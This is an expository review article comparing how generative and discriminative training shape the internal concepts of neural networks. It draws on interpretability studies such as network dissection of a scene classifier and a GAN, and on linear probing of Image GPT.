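# Do generative and discriminative training produce different internal concepts?

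## The two kinds of training, and how concepts inside a network are measured

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a stack of layers, each of which performs a fairly simple numerical operation on the output of the layer below. Training adjusts the numbers in those layers until the network does well at some task, and the tasks fall into two broad families. In generative training, the network learns to model or reproduce the data itself, for example by predicting the next word of a text, removing noise from a picture, or restoring hidden parts of it. Chatbots and image generators come mainly from this kind of training. In discriminative training, the network learns to tell inputs apart, for example by naming the object in a photograph or picking out which two crops come from the same photograph. Image classifiers and the encoders behind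 image search are trained mainly this way.

Each layer of a network computes a vector of activations, which is that layer's representation of the input. A concept is a property that people can name, such as "tree" or "French text", and that researchers can read from a representation or write into it. The kind of training might change which concepts form, in which layers they appear, and how easily people can read or steer them. This is hard to test because generative and discriminative training overlap, and every method for examining a network's internals misses something.

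### Modelling the data or modelling the label

The distinction between generative and discriminative models is older than deep networks. A generative model represents $p(x)$, the probability of an input $x$, or $p(x,y)$, the probability of the input and its label $y$ together. A discriminative model represents only $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of the label given the input. A model of $p(x,y)$ can also classify, but only indirectly, by using Bayes' rule to compute $p(y \mid x)$. The statistician Vladimir Vapnik advised against this approach: "never solve a more general problem as an intermediate step".

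*On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Ng and Jordan, 2001) is the classical test of that advice. It compares naive Bayes, which counts how often each feature occurs in each class, with logistic regression, which fits the boundary between the classes directly. Both produce a linear decision rule, so they differ mainly in how they are fitted. With unlimited data, logistic regression makes at most as many errors as naive Bayes. But it may need a number of examples proportional to $n$, the number of features, to get near its best, whereas naive Bayes can approach its own, higher error with a number proportional to $\log n$. Naive Bayes estimates each feature's frequency in each class separately, and the chance that any one estimate is badly off falls exponentially with the number of examples, so the number needed to make all $2n$ estimates accurate grows only logarithmically with $n$.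 (The result needs further conditions, for instance that features are independent within a class and that a fixed share of them are relevant to the label.) Experiments on 15 datasets supported this analysis, with the generative model ahead on small samples and the discriminative one catching up as the samples grew.

The regimes hold only partly in modern networks. In *Generative or Discriminative?*, Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, from scratch on nine text-classification datasets. With twelve layers, the generative models led when examples were scarce, and their lead shrank as the data grew. With one layer, every model performed close to chance on small samples, and no crossover appeared. With twelve layers and plenty of data, a network trained to fill in missing words performed best, which one would not have expected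 from the classical account.

All of this concerns error rates. Naive Bayes and logistic regression have no hidden layers in which a concept could sit. What carries over to deep networks is the arithmetic underneath:

$$\log p(x,y) = \log p(y \mid x) + \log p(x)$$

Discriminative training rewards only the first term on the right. Dai, Lu and Wu (2014), in *Generative Modeling of Convolutional Neural Networks*, show that when a network gives each class a score for an image, adding the same quantity to every score leaves $p(y \mid x)$ unchanged, even if that quantity is a function of the image. A classification loss therefore doesn't depend on anything that affects all the class scores equally, whereas a generative loss does.

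The same three researchers also trained identical convolutional networks both ways, a very early comparison of this kind. The discriminative update compares the true label's score with the scores of other labels for the same image, while the generative update compares the image's score with the scores of other images for the same label. Generative training gave a lower error rate on handwritten digits (0.85% against 1.03%) but a higher one on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs (45.8% against 40.7% for the network AlexNet). Generative training followed by discriminative training did best on both. These results are evidence that the objective affects accuracy, and that which objective does better can depend on the data.

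### Five losses

A loss is the number that training tries to lower. Five of them cover nearly all the networks at issue.

- Classification: $-\log p(y \mid x)$. The loss is low when the network gives the correct label a high probability.
- Contrastive training, in its commonest form, InfoNCE: $-\log \dfrac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_i')/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j')/\tau)}$. Here $z_i$ and $z_i'$ represent two views of one item, sim is a similarity score and $\tau$ a scaling constant; the loss falls as a view picks out its partner from among $K$ candidates.
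- Masked prediction: $-\sum_{j \in M} \log p(x_j \mid x_{\setminus M})$. The network restores the hidden pieces $M$ from the visible ones.
- Next-token prediction: $-\sum_{j} \log p(x_j \mid x_1, \dots, x_{j-1})$. The network predicts each word piece or pixel from those before it.
- Diffusion training, for images: $\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t) \rVert^2$. The network sees $x_t$, an image mixed with random noise $\epsilon$ at level $t$, and estimates the noise.

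Words are discrete, so text diffusion commonly replaces more and more of them with a mask symbol instead of adding smooth noise. Its loss amounts to a weighted sum of masked-prediction losses, a connection that Kasa and colleagues take from earlier work.

The two kinds of training look less distinct when their formulas are compared, because each step of next-token prediction is a classification. The network scores every entry in a vocabulary and is trained with the same loss as an image classifier, with the next token as the label. The training counts as generative because each token serves as the label once and, by the chain rule of probability, the log-probabilities from all the steps add up to $\log p(x)$. Masked prediction predicts only part of the input at a time, commonly about 15% of the words, and its probabilities do not multiply into a probability for the whole text, which is why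 Kasa and colleagues call it "pseudo-generative".

Contrastive training is also hard to classify as generative or discriminative. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (van den Oord, Li and Vinyals, 2018) introduced the InfoNCE loss and notes that it is the loss for classifying which candidate is the true match. But no person supplies a label, and the score that minimises the loss is proportional to $p(x \mid c)/p(x)$, which is how much likelier a piece of data $x$ becomes once its context $c$ is known. This ratio is a property of the data distribution, and the network learns it without modelling $p(x)$ itself.

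### How much of the input must a network keep?

Losses are more usefully compared by how much of the input their targets force the network to keep than by name. Van den Oord and colleagues note that a label drawn from 1,024 categories carries 10 bits, while an image may carry thousands.

In a toy world, every image has three independent attributes, each with two equally likely values. The object is a cat or a car, the colour is red or blue, and the background is indoors or outdoors. There are eight kinds of image, so specifying one takes 3 bits.

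A classifier trained to tell cats from cars needs only 1 bit of information about each image. Once its representation separates the two classes, the loss can reach zero, and encoding the colour or the background cannot lower it further.

Contrastive training can use two views of each image that share the object and background but are recoloured independently at random. Matching the object rules out half the candidates, and matching the background rules out half of the rest. The colour of one view doesn't help identify the other. The network therefore needs 2 bits, and with $K$ candidates its loss cannot fall below $\log_2 K - 2$ bits.

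A full model of the image needs the object, colour and background, because each of them affects many pixels. The top half of a red car in a street, for example, gives a lot of information about the bottom half, so a network that predicts the remaining pixels well has to retain all three attributes. This would not be true if an image were just three symbols, one for each attribute. Independent attributes do not predict one another, so a next-token predictor would have no use for the earlier symbols and would only have to learn how often each symbol occurs.

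Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021) prove a result about the middle case in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*. They divide the factors behind an image into content, which augmentation (the random cropping, recolouring and so on that produces the views) never changes, and style, which it may change. If the image uniquely determines its factors, and some smoothness conditions hold, contrastive training with InfoNCE recovers the content and drops the style. They prove a matching result for a generative model fitted to pairs of views. In this theory, the augmentation determines which factors are kept in both families.

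These counts are minimums, and a network may keep more than its task requires. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, built nearly the same toy world, with ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours, and trained two standard image networks to classify by one attribute. The other two attributes were still readable from the upper layers at rates above chance, but less so than before training, so training had partly suppressed them. Some of the information in a classifier beyond its labels is therefore left over from its random starting weights.

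A network may also keep less than the count suggests. Tian, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?*, trained networks on digits moving across a background photograph and controlled which factors the two views shared. After training, they froze each network and tested what a linear readout could recover. Guessing gives an error of about 90% on both classification tasks.

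| What the two views share | Digit error | Background error | Digit position, error in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 16.8% | 88.6% | 13.6 |
| Position | 57.9% | 87.6% | 3.95 |
| Background | 88.6% | 51.7% | 16.1 |
| Digit and position | 14.5% | 88.9% | 13.7 |
| All three | 88.8% | 56.3% | 16.2 |
| (Supervised training, for comparison) | 3.4% | 45.3% | 0.93 |

The first three rows match the theory closely, except that some digit information survives when only position is shared. The fifth row does not match it. With every factor available, the network relied on the background and discarded the digit, probably because the background alone was enough to find the match most of the time. Contrastive training requires a network to encode at most what the views share, and a shortcut can satisfy most of that requirement. *Rethinking Minimal Sufficient Representation in Contrastive Learning*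 (2022) raises the related concern that such networks over-fit to the shared information and miss information that later tasks need.

In *Improving Transferability of Representations via Augmentation-Aware Self-Supervision*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2021) tested what happens to colour, the attribute that the toy example discards. They trained networks with SimSiam, a relative of contrastive training that matches views of an image without using mismatched pairs. Stronger colour changes between views left less colour information in the representation and lowered accuracy at recognising flowers. Adding a second loss, for estimating how the two views differed, raised flower accuracy from 59.2% to 72.2% in one setting. Supervised networks also gained, though less (76.1% to 78.2%). Their training also pushes them to ignore colour, because they must give every recoloured copy of an image the same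 label.

Real networks do not discard colour completely, however. *The Influences of Color and Shape Features in Visual Contrastive Learning* (2023) reports that contrastive representations rely more on colour and encode less about shape than supervised ones do, and attributes this to the augmentations. *Feature Dropout* (2022) observes that standard augmentations include hue shifts and conversion to grey, although telling bird species apart requires colour. Full invariance to colour would ruin the representation for such tasks, so invariance cannot fully explain why the augmentations help.

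Lee and colleagues estimated colour information with InfoNCE. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* that InfoNCE is not a valid estimator of shared information. The downward trend, which the flower results support, therefore deserves more trust than any particular value in bits. Ryu and colleagues also built a more accurate estimator and found that training with it did not improve the representations. How a network arranges information seems to matter at least as much to its usefulness as how much information it holds.

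### The hypothesis of richer representations

The toy example suggests a general conjecture that if modelling the whole input is more demanding, generative networks should have richer internal representations. Peters, DiCarlo and colleagues, a group of vision scientists drawn about equally from both sides of the generative-discriminative debate, cautiously make this conjecture in *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?* (2024). A generative and a discriminative system can reach the same final answer about a scene, with the same uncertainty, but the generative system computes it from representations that capture the statistical structure of the data, for instance how likely each scene is and what image it would produce. They write that "intermediate representations may, therefore, be richer under the generative framework."

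The word "may" is warranted, because the same group acknowledges that a network trained purely to classify could also capture aspects of the joint distribution that it wasn't trained to capture. Hermann and Lampinen's leftover attributes are a modest example of a network representing more than its task requires. "Richer" is also vague. It could mean that people can read more concepts from a layer, that concepts become readable earlier, that single units stand for them, or that changing them changes the output in a sensible way. A network could be richer in one of these respects and poorer in another, and each has to be measured differently.

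### Instruments

The most common method is the linear probe. Researchers freeze the network, record a layer's activations for many inputs and train a linear classifier to predict the concept from them. Repeating this at every layer gives a depth profile. In AlexNet, for example, Hermann and Lampinen found that attributes irrelevant to the task were easiest to decode at the last convolutional layer, and harder at each fully connected layer above it. A linear probe can miss information that is present in a nonlinear form. When van den Oord and colleagues probed a speech network for 41 speech sounds, a linear probe reached 64.6% accuracy and a probe with one hidden layer reached 72.5%, close to the 74.6% of a fully supervised network. A low score may therefore reflect how a concept is encoded rather than its absence, and a high score means little unless it is compared with the score of an untrained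 network. The standard probe is logistic regression, the discriminative classifier in Ng and Jordan's comparison. *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reconsiders naive Bayes, the generative one, as a probe because it can need fewer examples.

A finer-grained method matches objects in images to single units, which are neurons or convolutional filters. In an image network, a unit's activations form a map over the picture. Researchers take images in which people have outlined every object and mark the region where the unit responds most strongly. To test whether the unit detects trees, for example, they divide the area shared by this region and the trees by the total area the two cover. If the ratio is high enough, the unit counts as a tree unit. The method misses concepts that nobody has outlined and concepts spread across several units.

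Sparse autoencoders address that second problem. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained on the activations $h$ of a larger one. It rewrites $h$ as a list of features $f$, almost all of them zero, and rebuilds an approximation $\hat{h}$ from the list. In the simplest version, its loss is $\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$, where the second term penalises the use of many features at once. Researchers then name each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it. However, the features depend on the autoencoder's settings. A larger autoencoder may split "dog" into breeds, and two training runs on the same activations can yield different features, so an apparent difference between two networks may come from the autoencoders instead.

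CKA, or centered kernel alignment, skips the naming of concepts and compares whole representations. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold two networks' activations for the same inputs, one input per row, with the average subtracted from each column. The linear version is

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score is 1 when the two arrange the inputs identically up to rotation and overall scale, and 0 when the arrangements are unrelated. Theory has its own account of when separately trained networks ought to agree; CKA only measures whether they do. A few directions with large variation dominate the score, so two networks can look nearly identical by CKA and still differ on a concept that occupies a small corner of the space.

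These four methods find which concepts are present in a network, but testing whether the network uses them requires an intervention. In ablation, researchers set a unit, a feature or a layer's output to zero or to its average value and observe what the network can no longer do. If removing a few units eliminates a concept, the concept is localized in those units. Ablation can make an important unit seem unused when other units carry the same information.

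Steering tests a concept by changing a network's activations and checking how the output changes. A common method computes a direction $v$ by subtracting the average activation for inputs without the concept from the average for inputs with it. It then replaces $h$ with $h + \alpha v$ while the network runs. If this makes trees appear in the picture or turns the text French, the direction has a causal effect on the output. However, a large $\alpha$ pushes the activations outside their normal range, so the output may change or degrade for reasons unrelated to the concept. Steering results are also hard to compare between the two families, because an image generator produces a visible result, while a classifier only shifts its label probabilities and a contrastive encoder only returns another vector. Some of the apparent steerability of generative models comes from this difference in outputs.

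### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

Most published comparisons of generative and discriminative networks use models that differ in many ways besides their training objective. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) criticise research on human-like vision for this, and avoid the problem by using an energy-based model that combines both objectives in one network. For example, they note that generative image models seemed to rely more on shape to recognise objects than classifiers did, as people do, but that other researchers partly reproduced this advantage by blurring fine detail out of a classifier's inputs.

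Five things need to match: data, architecture, size, augmentation and random seed.

Training data is the first thing to match between models, because a network can hardly form a concept that is absent from its data. Kasa and colleagues therefore trained every model from scratch on the same texts, to exclude the influence of earlier training data. Architecture is harder to match, since part of it follows from the objective. A next-token predictor must not use the words to the right, whereas a network that fills in missing words uses those on both sides, and this alone could cause a difference between the two. Model size can also reverse a ranking. In Kasa and colleagues' experiments, text diffusion was the best method on small samples at six layers but close to guessing at one layer.

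Augmentation is the easiest thing for image studies to get wrong. It defines the task in contrastive training, and Lee and colleagues showed that it also shapes supervised networks. Designers of image generators tend to leave out changes such as recolouring, because a generator trained on recoloured photographs will learn to produce them. So when a generator holds more colour information than a contrastive encoder, the recolouring used to train the encoder may explain the whole difference.

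The random seed sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples. Hermann and Lampinen found that trained networks resembled an untrained network more than they resembled networks trained on a different task. They also found that representations were less consistent from run to run for features that are hard to extract than for easy ones. A difference between one generative network and one discriminative network is therefore evidence of an effect of the objective only if it exceeds the difference between two networks that share an objective and differ only in their seed.

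## Object units in a scene classifier and in an image generator

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) made an early direct comparison of discriminative and generative networks. They used network dissection to study both a network that classifies photographs of scenes and networks that generate such photographs. They found units that match objects in both, mostly in the last layers of the classifier and the middle layers of the generators. Most of this difference is explained by the direction in which the networks run rather than by their training objectives, because a generator goes from a code to an image and a classifier goes the opposite way.

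### How network dissection works

*Network Dissection* (2017) introduced this way of matching a convolutional network's filters to concepts that people can name. The 2020 procedure has six steps.

1. Run the network on many images, record the unit's map for each one, and enlarge the map to the size of the image.
2. Find the level that the unit exceeds at only 1% of all positions across all images. The positions above that level form the unit's active region.
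3. Use a separate segmentation network, which learned from pictures that people had outlined, to mark the pixels that show each of 1,825 concepts (objects, parts of objects, materials and colours).
4. Compute the overlap between the active region and each concept.
5. Label the unit with the concept that overlaps most, and ignore the label if the overlap is below 4%.
6. Set the unit's output to zero, or force it to a high value, and measure how the network's output changes.

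The overlap score is called intersection over union, or IoU:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{u,c} = \frac{P(\text{unit } u \text{ is active and concept } c \text{ is present})}{P(\text{unit } u \text{ is active or concept } c \text{ is present})}$$

The probabilities are calculated over all positions in all images. A generator has no input image, so the segmentation network labels the generator's output images instead.

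A pass mark of 4% looks very lenient, and *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises network dissection for the poor match between units and the regions where people see a concept. Scores are low partly because the active region always covers 1% of positions, so a concept that fills a share $p$ of all pixels, with $p$ above 1%, can score at most $0.01/p$. If trees fill a tenth of all pixels, a perfect tree unit scores 10%, and a concept that fills more than a quarter of all pixels cannot pass. The segmentation network's labels are also rough, with an average IoU of only 23.4% on objects.

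IoU has held up fairly well as a way of checking labels. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested whether 18 scores drop when a concept becomes too narrow or too broad. Only five passed, including IoU. Their example is a unit that responds to dogs and cats. If researchers look only at the images that activate it, "animal" fits as well as "pet". IoU penalises "animal" because the unit doesn't respond to bears and monkeys.

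### The scene classifier

The classifier was VGG-16, which has 13 convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. It was trained on Places365, which contains 1.8 million photographs in 365 scene classes, such as "ski resort" and "bedroom". Although the photographs were labelled only by scene, the 512 units of the last convolutional layer matched 51 object classes, 22 object parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. The units two layers earlier matched only 28 object classes but slightly more parts (25).

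One unit in the last layer matched airplanes, with an IoU of 9.0%, although no scene class is called "airplane". Bau and colleagues used it as an airplane detector on ImageNet, whose images the network had never seen. With a single threshold, it reached 85.6% balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on airplanes and on everything else.

To test whether the network relies on such units, the researchers removed each one separately and measured how much worse the network became at telling one scene class from all the others. They then removed groups of them, without retraining. For ski resorts, the four most important units matched snow, mountains, houses and trees.

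| Units left in the last convolutional layer | Ski resort against other scenes (chance 50%) | All 365 classes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All except the 4 most important | 64.0% | |
| All except the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The other classes behaved similarly. Removing each class's 20 most important units reduced its accuracy to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 instead lowered it by only 3.6 points. So recognising one kind of scene depends mainly on about 4% of the layer's units. Different scenes can share these units, and the units that matched concepts best were the ones that mattered to many scene classes, as one would expect of a snow or tree detector.

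### The image generator

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers, called the code, into an image, and the discriminator learns to tell these images from real photographs. The generator improves by producing images that the discriminator mistakes for real photographs. This counts as generative training because the network learns to produce data, and no person supplies labels. But a GAN is a less pure example than a next-token predictor, because it never computes $p(x)$ and its generator learns about real photographs only through the discriminator, which is a classifier.

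Bau and colleagues dissected a Progressive GAN trained on 2.2 million photographs of kitchens. The network produces 256×256 images through 15 convolutional layers. The units in layer 5 matched the largest variety of objects and parts. Nineteen were for objects, 41 for parts of objects, one for a material and six for colours.

A match of this kind shows only a correlation. One unit that matched windows predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether a generated kitchen would have a large window, but the generator also produced large windows when that unit was inactive. Other units can presumably produce large windows too.

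The researchers ran a causal test on a GAN trained on photographs of churches. They ranked the units of layer 4 by their overlap with trees and switched off the top 20. Tree pixels fell by 53.3% over 10,000 generated images. The buildings did not change, and where a tree had stood in front of a wall, the image now showed the wall and its windows. The researchers also forced on 20 door units at chosen positions. This produced doors on buildings, in a size and style that suited each building and most easily where there was already a window, but hardly ever in the sky or on a tree.

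Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) had earlier traced this effect from layer to layer in *GAN Dissection*. They made the same change to the door units' activations at layer 4 in many positions and measured how later layers changed. The effect grew until about layer 12, and it grew less among trees and sky than on buildings. Later layers therefore determine whether the change at layer 4 produces a door in the image. The study also examined units throughout a GAN trained on living rooms. Almost no units in the first layer matched an object, apart from two that tended to match the ceiling. The variety of object units peaked in layers 4 to 6, and from layer 10 onwards the units matched materials, edges and colours.

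Some objects were much harder to remove than others. In generated conference rooms, switching off 20 units erased most of the people, curtains and windows, but only made tables and chairs smaller or sparser. Windows were also hard to remove from bedrooms. The researchers suggest that the generator hasn't learned to produce a conference room without chairs, since conference rooms always have them. It could equally be that other units still produce the chairs. In the living-room GAN, for example, 65 of the 512 units in layer 4 matched sofas, so switching off 20 would leave at least 45.

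The removal results do not show which network localizes concepts more. The classifier lost nearly nine tenths of its above-chance accuracy on ski resorts, and the church generator lost about half its trees. But the researchers chose the classifier's units by how much damage removing each one caused, and the generator's units by overlap. In *GAN Dissection*, choosing tree units by their measured causal effect removed more trees than choosing them by overlap. The outcomes also differ in kind, because a ski resort is a scene that the classifier recognises from several objects, and a tree is one such object.

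### End versus middle

Counting layers from each network's input makes the peaks look far apart. Counting from the image, which is the classifier's input and the generator's output, gives a different result. Bau and colleagues do not make this comparison, but it follows from the layer sizes they list.

| | Classifier (VGG-16) | Generator (Progressive GAN) |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Image to label | Code to image |
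| Layer with most object units, counted from the input | 13th of 13 convolutional layers | 5th of 15 |
| The same layer, counted from the image | 13th | 11th |
| Size of the unit's map | 14×14 | 16×16 |
| Size of the image | 224×224 | 256×256 |
| Image pixels per position on the map | 16×16 | 16×16 |

In both networks, object units are most varied in layers where each map position covers a square of 16 by 16 pixels, a plausible scale for objects. In layers much closer to the image, each unit covers a patch too small to hold a sofa. On a 4×4 map, each position covers a sixteenth of the picture, which is too coarse to follow a sofa's outline. The scoring rule probably contributes, since a unit can score well only if its enlarged map can trace the concept's shape.

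The word "end" is also misleading for the classifier, because three more layers follow the last convolutional one. These layers have no map over the picture, so dissection cannot score them. Object units may peak in the last convolutional layer only because it is the last one the method can examine.

Equal resolution is only a partial explanation, though. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) found that object units became more common with depth in four classifiers, including GoogLeNet and ResNet-152, whose last convolutional layers have maps of only 7×7. The best scale for objects therefore seems to be a range of coarse map sizes, which includes those of the generator's layers 4 to 6 (8×8 to 16×16). The remaining difference is that the generator has even coarser layers next to its code, which hold almost no object units, and VGG-16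 has no convolutional layers that coarse to compare them with.

### Differences in data and architecture

The classifier also matched more whole objects than parts, while the reverse was true of the generator. This difference may reflect the training data, since the kitchen generator was trained on one kind of room and the classifier on 365 kinds of scene, leaving far fewer classes of object for the generator's units to match. It may also reflect the objective, because a network that draws an oven must get its door and top right, whereas one that recognises kitchens only has to detect the oven. The published counts are also not quite comparable, because those for the classifier are of distinct concepts and those for the generator are of units.

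These counts can also change substantially when the training objective stays the same. In *GAN Dissection*, units matched more than 40% more types of objects, parts and materials when the discriminator was given statistics about a whole batch of images. Zhou and colleagues found that classifiers with newer architectures had a larger number of distinct detectors than AlexNet, that training on scenes produced more than training on ImageNet, and that batch normalization, a common aid to training, sharply reduced the number. Changing the random starting weights had little effect.

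Zhou and colleagues also came closer to isolating the effect of the training objective by comparing AlexNets trained on labels with networks trained on unlabelled images or video, nearly all of them also built on AlexNet. Some of the unlabelled tasks were generative in that the network predicted part of the picture, such as a missing region or the colours of a grey photograph. Training on scene labels gave the most distinct detectors. Networks trained without labels had many texture units but few object units, and the one that learned to colour grey photographs had almost no colour units, presumably because its input contained no colour. These results run against the idea that modelling more of the input gives a network more readable concepts. However, the training data varied along with the task, and the tasks were early ones.

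Later, however, *UniMoCo* (2021) applied dissection to contrastive networks trained with different shares of labelled images and found no clear trend in the number of distinct detectors. Its network trained without labels had more detector units in total than a network trained by ordinary classification. Concept units evidently do not require labels, and the contrast that Zhou and colleagues saw may have been due to the particular unlabelled tasks used at the time.

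### Are single units the right place to look?

All these counts rest on the assumption that a network stores a concept along the axis of one unit. Zhou and colleagues tested this by randomly rotating the 256-dimensional representation in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, so that each new axis was a mixture of all the old units. A rotation loses no information, and after the researchers retrained the layers above, accuracy was nearly the same (51.7% with the rotation, 51.9% without). But the number of distinct concepts that matched an axis fell by 80%. Concepts in this network therefore line up with units far more than chance would produce, although classification does not require it.

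*The Spotlight Resonance Method* (Bird, 2025) attributes this alignment to activation functions, the nonlinear operations that most networks apply to each unit separately. If that is right, whether a concept occupies a single unit depends partly on architecture, and a difference in unit counts may be weak evidence of the training objective's effect.

A second dispute concerns what counts as a detector. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs...*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) examined a unit in AlexNet. Of the 60 images that activated it most, 59 showed monarch butterflies, but these were only 5% of the monarchs in the collection. At an activation threshold low enough to include most of the monarchs, over 99% of the images above it showed something else. Units that dissection had labelled "bus", including one in a VGG-16 trained on Places365, did no better.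 The researchers conclude that such classifiers do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers. They did not test GAN units.

Much of this disagreement comes from the choice of measure. Monarchs made up 0.17% of the images, so false alarms would outnumber hits even for a very good unit. Gale and colleagues also report that the unit's informedness (its hit rate plus its rate of correct rejections, minus one) was 0.82, which converts to a balanced accuracy of 91%. That is higher than the 85.6% that Bau and colleagues cite as evidence for their airplane unit. Both units carry a lot of information about their concept, but neither would reliably pick out a rare object by itself. Gale and colleagues accept that how selective a unit must be to be called an "object detector" is a question of terminology.

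In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) tested whether networks need selective units by adding a term to the training loss that penalised units for responding more to one class than to the rest. In one network, average selectivity fell by a factor of about 20 while accuracy fell by roughly 2%. In another, reducing selectivity raised accuracy by over 2%. They also point out that removal experiments show only what happens when a trained network loses a unit it had learned to use. A network that had never formed the unit might have worked without it. Their result is limited as evidence against object units because it concerns selectivity for the labelled classes. A tree unit that contributes to dozens of scene classes would score low on their index.

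VGG-16 and Progressive GAN are now historical systems. Research on the internals of networks has largely moved from single units to directions that combine many units, mainly because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, which is the reason given in the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) describes network dissection as probably the first framework for comparing interpretability across models, but uses sparse autoencoders for its own comparison of vision models to avoid such neurons. *DUNE* (2026) still studies units but tries to separate each unit's meanings, starting from the image regions that activate it most strongly.

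Researchers still study single units, however. *LINE* (2026) labels neurons in image classifiers, then deletes the named object from the photograph, whereas the earlier removal test deleted the neuron from the network. When the volcano or the steam train was removed, the corresponding neuron's activation fell almost to zero, although the editing model sometimes failed to remove the object or left artefacts. Among generators, *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) identifies six neurons for "church" in Stable Diffusion 1.4, a diffusion model. It compares each neuron's activity across all of generation with and without the word in the prompt, because activity at any one step was not enough to identify them. A single map per unit, as in the GAN studies, would not capture how activity varies across steps.

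The strongest recent case for single units concerns language models. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of components that accounts for how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between singular and plural verbs. About 200 neurons were nearly sufficient, a set as compact as one made of sparse-autoencoder features. They used the activations inside each block's feed-forward layer, just after the nonlinear operation. When they used the layer's outputs instead, the sets were about 100 times larger, as Bird's account would predict. In the chat version of the model, changing a single neuron was enough to switch the top answer from a state's capital to the state itself on most of 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?"

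How closely concepts match individual units also depends on the kind of network. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a language model whose architecture allows only a few neurons to be active at once. Its neurons scored 43% higher on an automated test of interpretability than those of an ordinary model with the same loss. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) studied the running sum that passes from block to block in language models and found only a slight preference for individual axes, much weaker than in convolutional vision networks. Counting concept units, though informative about VGG-16, could therefore badly understate what a language model represents.

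## Image models trained to predict the next pixel

The scene classifier took an image as input, whereas the GAN produced one as output, and the resolution changed from layer to layer in both. This made it hard to isolate any effect of the training objective. A network that predicts an image pixel by pixel avoids both problems, because it takes an image as input, as a classifier does, and all its layers have the same width and cover the same positions. It also has the architecture of a language model. Linear probes identify object classes best from the middle layers of such networks, whereas in classifiers they usually do so best from the layers just before the output.

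### From a picture to a sequence

*Generative Pretraining from Pixels* (Chen, Radford and colleagues, 2020) introduced OpenAI's Image GPT, the best-known network of this kind. It uses the transformer design of GPT-2, an early language model also from OpenAI, but was trained on pixels instead of words.

A transformer compares every position in a sequence with every other, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the sequence's length. A standard colour photograph of 224×224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, which is far too many. The researchers shortened the sequence by shrinking each photograph to 32×32, 48×48 or 64×64 pixels and replacing each pixel's red, green and blue values with a single entry from a palette of 512 colours. A 32×32 image, read row by row from the top left, then becomes 1,024 tokens. Vertical neighbours are 32 places apart in this sequence, and the network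 has to learn from the data that they are neighbours because its design doesn't encode the image's two-dimensional layout.

The network converts each token into a vector, adds a learned vector for its position and passes the result through a stack of blocks. In each block, attention brings in information from earlier positions, and a small feed-forward network then processes each position separately. Both steps add their results to the vector instead of replacing it. After the last block, a linear map turns the vector at each position into 512 scores, one for each possible colour of the next pixel. Training lowers the same next-token loss used for language models, with colours in place of words. To complete a half-finished picture, the network draws a colour from its predicted probabilities, appends it to the sequence and repeats.

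The version with the best-documented layers has 48 blocks and 1.4 billion parameters. It was trained on ImageNet without the labels. The only augmentation was resizing and cropping, so the network was not trained to ignore colour.

### Where object classes are readable

Chen and colleagues averaged each layer's activations over all positions and fitted a linear probe to the averages. Accuracy rose with depth until around the middle layers, then declined towards the output. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the best layer reached 96.3% accuracy. The final layer scored 2.4 points lower, so its error rate was about two thirds higher, at roughly 6.1% compared with 3.7%. Accuracy also had a single peak across the layers on two other collections.

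The decline is real but modest. OpenAI's *Image GPT*, the company's own summary of the work, describes feature quality as rising sharply with depth and then falling mildly. A large convolutional network trained on ImageNet labels scored 94.0% on CIFAR-10, so even Image GPT's final layer came close to it. (The comparison somewhat favours Image GPT, which was trained at CIFAR's low resolution.)

Linear probe accuracy for object classes is almost guaranteed to rise towards the end of a good classifier, because the classifier's last step is a linear readout of the class from the layer before it. Probing for object classes therefore tests a classifier on what it was trained to predict, whereas a pixel predictor learns these classes only as a by-product. This explains much of the contrast between the two depth profiles, which would probably reverse if researchers probed for the colour of the next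 pixel.

It is more surprising that learning to predict pixels makes image classes so readable to a probe. Two findings link this to the generative objective. Probe accuracy rose as the prediction loss fell during training, and larger networks had both lower losses and higher probe accuracy. On ImageNet images shrunk to 32×32 pixels, probe accuracy at the best layer was 41.9% for a network with 76 million parameters, 54.5% for one with 455 million and 60.3% for one with 1.4 billion.

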